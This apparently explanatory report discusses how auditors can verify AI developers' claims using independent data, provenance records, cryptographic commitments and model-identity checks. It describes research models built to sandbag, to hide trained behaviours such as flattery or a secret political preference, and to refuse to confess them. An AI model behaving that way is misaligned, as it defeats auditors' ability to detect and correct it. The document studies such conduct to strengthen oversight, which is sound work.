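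In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution to a task sharply improved its performance, which revealed that it was sandbagging, and the team finished with two correct answers out of five. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises. Researchers later found that training Oak on one correct solution would have raised its score on those exercises by 35 percentage points, while training it on solutions to other kinds of task had revealed nothing. So even an auditor with full access to a model may need an example from the exact task on which the model is hiding its ability. The method also improved some harmless models, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging.

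The game used only five models and one blue team, so it can reveal weaknesses in a method but cannot measure its error rate. For the larger *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

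| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with varied prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
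| Transcripts from a set of stock test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looked inside the model. They did well because a second model supplied many different inputs. Without it, the same techniques were no better than chat. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic. An investigator that never posed as such a user would miss this behaviour. When the second model helped generate users' messages, the investigator found it in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

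With stock scenarios, the investigator found in 41 of 64 attempts that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the scenarios, compared with 60 using chat alone. When the investigator had the stock transcripts, it asked fewer questions of its own and based many of those on ideas from the transcripts. A developer's dataset could distract a human auditor in the same way if the auditor opened it before writing their own list of situations.

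*AuditBench* is only weak evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't help auditors. Three of the five tools that used internals read activations from only 50 generic prompts, so they were unlikely to record a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. Stronger investigators may also use these tools better. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an auditor that succeeds on easy models should not assume its method works in general. Both research groups have released their models, so auditors can practise on them before an engagement.

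### Held-out data and the FrontierMath case

Independent test data lose much of their value once the developer has seen them. The developer could train the model on them, or use the test scores to choose between versions of the model, which fits the model to the test even without training on it. NIST prevents both by keeping its face photographs from developers. The history of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, shows how difficult withholding test data is when the developer pays for the test.

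The research group Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3, which had scored about 25% on the benchmark in OpenAI's own test. The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return.

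It did so later, after complaints from contributors and readers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problem statements and solutions for all but a held-out set, and Epoch AI could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but it did not do so consistently.

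In reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the benchmark's problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders might have no way to check it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could still use the benchmark to compare experimental models. In a statement quoted in the same discussion, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine but could not vouch for it, because Epoch AI was still building the held-out set.

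Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and promised to publish future funding and data access arrangements and tell contributors about them before they took part. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. Epoch AI chose these at random, so they should be about as hard as the rest, and a model that does much better on the rest would arouse suspicion.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* examines whether OpenAI's access to much of the benchmark raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score. In the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. In the hardest part, OpenAI had 28 of 48 problems, and the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access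 raised the score. But the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage. With groups of 237 and 53 problems, the gap in the main part would have needed to be about 15 points to be significant. An auditor should calculate this threshold before deciding how much data to hold out.

Comparing the developer's score with an outsider's is less informative. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Leaked answers could explain the gap, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, or that the scores may differ because OpenAI tested 180 problems and Epoch AI tested 290. Comparing seen and unseen problems in a single run avoids these three alternative explanations.

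Experts can also make mistakes when they build an independent dataset. An early check of FrontierMath found errors in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Keeping a test secret makes such errors harder to find because fewer people can examine it. An auditor can find more of them by having a second team check a random sample of the data before the audit and letting the developer challenge individual labels afterward.

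A newer benchmark avoids leaked answers by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. A model whose training data end before then cannot have learned the answers. As people publish solutions, Epoch AI can exclude those problems when it compares newer models. An auditor can similarly base prompts on events or software that appeared after the model's training data end.

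Hiding the answers is less useful in a deception test than in a mathematics test. A mathematics problem is valuable mainly because its solution is hard to find, so OpenAI could see the statements of the held-out problems in the main part without gaining much. In a deception test, anyone who reads a prompt can usually work out the honest reply, so the auditor has to hide the prompts. It also has to treat them as used once they have run on the developer's computers, unless it has strong evidence that nobody there could read them. Keeping a third of the prompts in reserve would let a later auditor test whether the next version of the model does better on the old prompts than on the unused ones.

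### Combining the developer's data with the auditor's

An auditor that refused all of the developer's data would often do a worse audit. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its staff use the model for and where the model has misbehaved before. The saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues built misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work and on some similar coding tasks. The researchers concluded that someone without data from those settings would struggle to tell these models from harmless ones. An outsider who had never seen a request from Anthropic's engineers could easily have written prompts that didn't trigger the misbehavior.

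Real logs also help make tests realistic. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of three Anthropic models in a simulated AI company. To check the simulation, the institute used it to rerun tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The models could not reliably distinguish the results from records of the original work. They could still distinguish the institute's safety scenarios from ordinary use, because of the tasks rather than the simulated surroundings. As a customer, the institute had its own logs and didn't need the developer's for this check. Other auditors can collect logs from their own use or from willing customers, though these may not resemble other people's use.

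The developer may already have expert-written prompts on hazardous subjects, such as growing a dangerous virus, and a secure place to keep them. An auditor that wrote its own would create a second dangerous collection.

Auditors can use the developer's knowledge without letting it choose the evidence:

- **The developer describes situations and the auditor writes the prompts.** The developer might report that its model sometimes hides failed tests when a deadline is near. The auditor then writes its own versions and adds situations that the developer did not mention.
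- **The developer supplies data to fit the probe and the auditor supplies all the test data.** If the developer claims that the probe works, biased fitting data will tend to lower its score on the auditor's examples, so the developer gains nothing from them. This does not hold if the auditor is using the probe to search for deception, since a developer might prefer a probe that finds none. In that case the auditor should also fit a probe on its own data.
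- **The developer supplies known failures.** The auditor asks for every case in which the probe missed a lie or the model misbehaved. It reports these separately and does not use them to estimate a rate.
- **The developer keeps hazardous prompts and the auditor selects them.** The developer gives each prompt a number and deposits a cryptographic hash of the whole collection. The auditor then picks numbers at random, and an expert with clearance from both sides checks on the developer's premises that the prompts match their descriptions.

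## Documenting where the data came from and what is missing

An auditor who uses any of the developer's data needs a provenance record of where each dataset came from, who selected it, and what they changed or left out. The record gives the auditor specific claims to check instead of assurances such as "a representative sample", but it cannot stop the developer from choosing favorable examples.

### The fields of a provenance record

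The table shows a record for an invented dataset. A developer has supplied replies from its coding assistant so that an auditor can test a deception probe.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | The exact log or database, and related ones that nobody searched | Customer sessions on European servers; US servers not searched |
| Date range | The period the records cover and the date of export | 1 June to 31 August 2026; exported 4 October |
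| Selection query | The exact search and how many records it returned | Sessions with a failed test whose final message contains "passed": 2,140 |
| Filters | Each automatic rule and how many records it removed | Duplicates: 340 |
| Exclusions | Everything a person removed, with reasons and numbers | Contracts forbid sharing: 210; unreadable files: 90 |
| Labels | Who labelled the records, their instructions and the number in each class | Two contractors, guide version 3: 150 deceptive, 1,290 honest, 60 unsure |
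| Changes | Edits to the content, and whether the originals still exist | A script replaced names in 412 replies; originals kept until 2028 |
| Model version | A hash of the weights, plus standing instructions, filters and tools | Two versions, because of an update on 20 July; hashes attached |
| Handling | Everyone who held the data or could edit them, with dates | Engineer A exported and filtered; a contractor labelled; engineer B sent the file |
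| File hash | A hash of the final file, and who computed it | Computed by engineer B on 19 October |

The auditor can use these numbers to check that the record is consistent. Subtracting 340, 210 and 90 from the 2,140 sessions the query returned leaves 1,500, which matches the total number of labels. If the figures did not add up, someone would have removed or added records without documenting it. The numbers also show how much the omissions could matter. If all 300 excluded replies and all 60 doubtful ones were deceptive, the count of deceptive replies would be 510 instead of 150.

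The exact wording of the query matters because a search for "passed" will miss records in which an assistant falsely reports "everything works now". OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* measured how many relevant documents a search can miss in a collection of more than 200,000. A keyword search found 79% of the known documents about the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* but only 57% of those about influenza, probably because people write the bacterium's name in fewer ways. An auditor can test a developer's query by running it on records already known to be relevant and counting how many it returns.

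If the model version changes partway through a dataset, as in the example, the auditor should report the probe's results for each version separately. Otherwise, a good result on the withdrawn version could hide a poor one on its replacement.

### What existing schemes cover

Developers can build on existing formats. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the history of data as a network of entities (such as files), activities (such as running a filter) and agents (people, organisations or software). Software companies use signed attestations, in formats such as in-toto and SLSA, to state which inputs and settings produced a particular program.

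| Field | Datasheets | W3C PROV | Signed software attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | Yes | Yes | Input files and the time of the step |
| Query and filters | In general terms | Yes, as an activity and its plan | Yes, as settings |
| Exclusions and reasons | Partly: whether the data are a sample, and of what | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Labeller and instructions | Partly | Yes, as an agent and a plan | No dedicated field |
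| Model version | No dedicated question | Yes, as an entity | Yes, if listed as an input |
| Handling | Who created and collected the data | Yes | The system that ran the step |
| Hash and signature | No | Not built in | Yes |

A datasheet is the easiest of the three for a person to read, and an attestation is the hardest to alter unnoticed. None of them requires the developer to report how many records each step removed, so the auditor has to ask for those counts separately. PROV and attestation formats allow extra fields, so one machine-readable file can hold the whole record. A signature shows who is responsible for a statement, but a developer can still sign a false one.

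### What hashes, commitments and signed logs prove

If an auditor recomputes a file's hash and gets the same value, the file is almost certainly the same one. But a match doesn't show that the data is representative, because the hash of a badly biased file would also match if the file were unchanged.

In an advance commitment, the developer hashes its full collection and gives the hash to the auditor before the auditor reveals its random numbers or tests. This shows that the collection existed by that date and prevents the developer from swapping records after learning which ones the auditor wants. If the content is short, such as a threshold, someone could find it by hashing every plausible value, so the developer can add a long random string before hashing and disclose the string later. A developer could also make several commitments and reveal only the convenient one, so the auditor should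 accept just one for each dataset. An auditor can also give the developer a hash of its secret analysis plan before seeing the data, and later show that it did not change the plan.

The developer can let the auditor check single records by arranging its hashes in a tree. It hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. A million records take 20 rounds. When the auditor draws record 417,233, the developer hands over that record and 20 other hashes, and the auditor uses them to recompute the root. A match shows that the record was in that position when the developer made the commitment, and the developer doesn't have to reveal any of the other 999,999 records.

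In a signed log, each entry includes a digital signature and the hash of the entry before it. The signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved the entry. If anyone alters or deletes an early entry, the later hashes no longer match. The log's owner could still rebuild and re-sign the entire log, so someone outside the company should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the log shows only what people entered, so it won't reveal that an engineer edited a copy of the data elsewhere without making an entry.

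### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A hash of the weights identifies the model that the auditor tested, but an outsider cannot compute the hash of a model running on a developer's servers. Most research on this problem aims to help customers who suspect that a provider is serving a cheaper model than the one they paid for. An auditor can use methods from this research to check whether the model on sale is the one it tested.

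Comparing replies takes the fewest resources but has serious limits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's replies from those of a copy that stored its numbers less precisely. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a provider can use the system prompt to make it give a different one. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can send those to the right model and everything else to a substitute, so test prompts should look like ordinary requests.

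A newer method does better when the provider replaces only some of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model assigns to it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that position under the claimed model. Replies from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which can shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold derived from many legitimate settings.

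In tests with 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a substitute, in 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request. The method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of them. It never detected it in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When another company served the same old release, the method detected the substitution 69% of the time.

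*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. But an auditor working on the developer's premises could collect replies from the public service and score them with the model under audit. The method also treats less precise copies of the model as legitimate, so an auditor who considers them a different product needs another test.

#### Trusted hardware

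A secure enclave can tie an audit result to a particular model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted code and test data. Neither can read what the other sent.
2. The enclave runs the test. The hardware signs a statement that links hashes of the model, code and data to the result.
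3. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave checks its hash against the log and refuses to run a model that doesn't match.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. If the developer had chosen test data that biased the result, the hardware would still have signed it.

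Companies already use hardware checks of this kind in their own services. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine working credentials only after checking the machine's signed statement against internal reference values. This check may protect Google's customers from a tampered machine, but an outside auditor would need the reference values to know which software Google had approved.

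Exact matching also creates work when a developer makes harmless changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes certificates that stop matching after any change to the AI pipeline. If a developer rewrites its standing instructions every week, the contract should specify which changes require a new test.

#### Cryptographic proofs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) replaces trust in a hardware maker with mathematics. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. It can then prove that a particular reply came from those weights without revealing them.

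FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary replies, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Anthropic warns that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the working code may not match exactly.

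Proving every reply would be impractical for most services, but an auditor needs only a random selection. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the provider produces proofs after the model has replied. The auditor could therefore collect replies through ordinary customer accounts and choose afterwards which ones the developer has to prove. If the developer had used another model for 1% of the replies, a random selection of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 299 proofs would take about 85 minutes and 5.6 gigabytes of storage. The developer would also have to prove some replies from the audit itself against the same commitment. Otherwise, the proofs would show only that customers all received one model, which might not be the one the auditor tested.

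FlashProve cannot yet confirm the source of many of the records that matter in an audit. Razzaq reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, and the transcript of an AI agent at work is usually far longer. The proofs cover replies, not activations, so an auditor that receives activations from the developer needs another way to confirm where they came from.

### Accurate records that leave something out

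A dataset could pass every check so far and still have a large gap. Social Science One, a programme that academics set up in 2018 to give researchers access to company data, distributed a Facebook dataset about the links people saw and shared. In September 2021, the New York Times reported that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users, although Facebook had told researchers that it covered all of them. The missing users were those whose activity did not reveal their political leaning. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

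Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem when he noticed that the data did not agree with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts. A hash would not have revealed it, because a hash would have shown only that researchers had exactly the file Facebook sent. Because the missing half was less politically engaged, a researcher who used the file to estimate how much political material Americans saw would probably have overestimated it, and a larger sample from the same file would not have corrected the error.

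A dataset can also be complete but describe an unusual period. During the 2020 US election, Facebook, now Meta, worked with academics on several experiments. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that users who saw the newest posts first saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users who kept Facebook's ranking algorithm. In a 2024 letter to the journal Science, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The users who kept the algorithm had therefore seen less misinformation than they normally would.

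Guess and colleagues had cautioned that their results might differ outside an election campaign or with another ranking system, and newspapers had reported some of the emergency changes in November 2020. The measurements could be correct for those months and still mislead a reader about how the algorithm ordinarily behaves. An AI developer could cause the same confusion by tightening a safety filter during the month the audit's transcripts come from. The provenance record should therefore list changes to the model and its safeguards during the sampled period and for some weeks before and after.

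### Anthropic's search for incidents

A search can also start from the wrong set of records, as Anthropic's search for hacking incidents did. The company began looking after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported the first three cases nine days later. To publish that quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agents missed the set that contained the fourth case.

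Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the fourth incident dated from January but went unnoticed until August. Having to hand records to METR exposed a gap that the internal search had missed.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts covered all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

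Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak test of the search. If a search catches each incident with probability r, it catches all four with probability r⁴. That is about 5% when r is 0.47, so four successes cannot rule out a search that misses half of all incidents. All four cases also came from tests that one outside partner had built, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Incidents from other sources might leave different signs.

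An auditor can test such a search more thoroughly by planting altered transcripts in many systems without telling the people who run the search. If the auditor plants 60 and the search finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar cases.

Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the searches found 46 different incidents, so about four remain. The estimate will usually be too low if both searches overlook the same kinds of incident.

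### How much missing records can change a result

Sometimes the auditor can count the missing records without seeing them. For example, a developer's computing logs might list 10,000 test runs while its archive holds only 9,000 transcripts. The auditor can then calculate the worst result the complete set could give.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,300 records at random from those available and finds no bad case. Solving the earlier sample-size formula for p, the share of bad records, gives the 95% upper limit:

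p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1300) = 0.0023, or 0.23%

Now suppose that 10% of all records are missing. The sample gives no information about them, so the cautious assumption is that every one could be bad. The limit for the complete set is then:

0.9 × 0.23% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.2%

A gap of this size can occur in a real investigation. METR estimated that the transcripts it received from OpenAI covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board.

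| Share of all records missing | Upper limit after 1,300 clean records | Upper limit after 13,000 clean records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

With a tenth of the records missing, reading ten times as many of the others lowers the limit by only 0.2 percentage points, so the auditor's time is better spent investigating the missing records. If a disk failure destroyed them regardless of their content, they probably resemble the rest, and a limit of 10.2% is far too pessimistic. If someone deleted them after an incident, the cautious assumption is more reasonable.

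Partial information about the missing records can also lower the limit. If the computing logs show that half of the missing runs had no access to tools, those runs could not have produced the behaviour under study. Only 5% of all records could then be both missing and bad, so the limit falls to 0.9 × 0.23% + 5%, or about 5.2%. If the developer recovers the missing transcripts from a backup, the auditor can draw a new random sample from the complete set and drop the assumption.

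## Reporting what the evidence supports

Even when an auditor keeps a complete provenance record, people will quote the conclusions without it, so the wording should make clear where the evidence came from. "The probe catches 90% of deceptive replies" could describe a test on replies the auditor wrote, a test on replies the developer sent, or a figure the auditor found in a company report.

### Three grades of conclusion

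An auditor can give each finding one of three grades:

- **Reproduced on independent data.** The auditor ran the model on examples that the developer neither chose nor saw in advance, and got the result itself.
- **Checked on supplied data.** The auditor recalculated or tested the result, but used examples or records from the developer.
- **Claim reviewed.** The auditor read the developer's account and judged whether the conclusion follows from it, without examining the underlying data.

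If the auditor draws a random sample from the developer's logs, the finding counts only as "checked" because the developer assembled the logs. The report should still say who drew the sample. A finding that needs several inputs gets the lowest grade among them. For example, if an auditor writes its own prompts but gets the activations as a file from the developer, the finding counts only as "checked".

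The table applies the grades to the hypothetical coding assistant from the earlier example. Its developer says a probe catches 90% of the assistant's deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Grade | Wording | Scope | Unverified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced on independent data | "At the developer's threshold, the probe caught 44 of the 50 instructed lies we collected (88%)." | Instructed lies, in the model version we tested | The false-alarm rate at that threshold; whether customers use this version |
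| Checked on supplied data | "The probe caught 90 of the 100 deceptive replies that the developer selected. We relabelled the replies and recalculated the scores." | These 100 replies, all of them instructed lies | How the developer chose the replies; whether the activations came from this model |
| Claim reviewed | "The developer reports a 90% catch rate. We read its description of the test but did not see the replies, labels or scores." | The test as the developer describes it | All the data and calculations |

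In the same example, the probe caught only 20 of 50 false reports about failed tests. That figure belongs beside the 88%, because many readers won't read an appendix. The false-alarm rate needs its own grade. If nobody outside the company examined the ordinary conversations used to measure it, the rate is a reviewed claim, however thoroughly the auditor tested the catch rate.

With 50 examples, the true catch rate on lies like the auditor's could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. The auditor should not calculate a similar range for the developer's 100 replies, because the formula for the range assumes random selection.

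The grades describe the source of the evidence, not its strength. Twenty independent prompts may be less informative than a developer's complete logs. An auditor can also hold a firm opinion about a claim it only reviewed, provided it explains why. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based its agreement on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. By reading the report closely, METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

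### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Nearly all the evidence came from the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR employees were based at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, together doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

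Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

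That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

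METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, the increase is half of the new total, so AI's contribution to the increase would be about 40% of Anthropic's progress, not 80%.

The benchmark estimate belongs in the "checked on supplied data" grade, because METR itself analyzed scores that Anthropic had measured. A version that reflects this grade could read: "From benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, we estimate that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. We did not test the unreleased models ourselves."

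Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the estimate on independent data. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR also tests public models itself, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from those tests two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Such tests don't depend on a developer's scores, but they cannot show how good a model is before its release.

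Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This leaves out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. It also changes the comparison, because the faster period had already begun a year earlier, in November 2025. An auditor can make such errors less likely by putting the scope and the comparison period in the same sentence as the number.

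### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

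METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It stated that the table and notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The table lets readers see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence well. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

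Anthropic published a less precise estimate of AI's effect on research speed than it gave in the private version of its risk report. Brinsa reports that the public version, from August, said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

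The difference could affect safety decisions. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The parliamentary correspondence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

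Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

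That agreement is useful evidence that METR did not badly misread the data, because Anthropic's staff know them best. But Anthropic also supplied the data, so its agreement cannot replace an outside check.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the assessment in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee privately. White had not explained in the letter why private disclosure would help competitors.

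### Publishing evidence as well as judgments

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors to simply verify companies' claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote that most of those claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an auditor wasn't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult questions of interpretation.

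Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy and test them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from rapid development than company staff, could help set safety standards. Everyone could also judge the auditors, so it would be harder for a developer to hire a friendly one unnoticed.

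She accepts that developers will need some redactions and that auditors have limited time. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

The case for confidentiality rests partly on safety. Anthropic withholds material that malicious actors could use, as well as commercially sensitive details, such as those about compute and training. If a report showed exactly how one company doubled its rate of progress, others might do the same, and governments would have less time to respond. A developer might also refuse to admit auditors if it expected its secrets to be published. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if the assessment couldn't be obtained otherwise.

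This case is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Cotra's main examples of what companies could learn from one another are alignment training and monitoring, and publishing a method for monitoring AI agents should mostly make other companies safer. Publishing an assessment of research speed is harder to justify, because the facts that support its conclusion may also help a competitor. That is a reason to withhold those facts from competitors, but not from a second auditor or a committee that can keep secrets.

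### Remedies for redacted evidence

| Remedy | What readers gain | What they still cannot check | Who else sees the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second auditor with full access | A separate judgment of the same evidence | Whether the developer's records are complete | One more organisation |
| Private disclosure to a regulator or parliament | A check by people the developer did not choose | The evidence itself | Officials and their advisers |
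| Statement of how redactions affect each conclusion | A list of conclusions that rest on hidden evidence | Whether the auditor interpreted that evidence well | Nobody |

A second auditor would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's assessment. Anthropic already has evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, so it could plausibly admit another team. The developer should not be the only party that chooses the second auditor. The two teams should write down their conclusions before comparing them, but they may still make the same mistake if both receive the same incomplete file.

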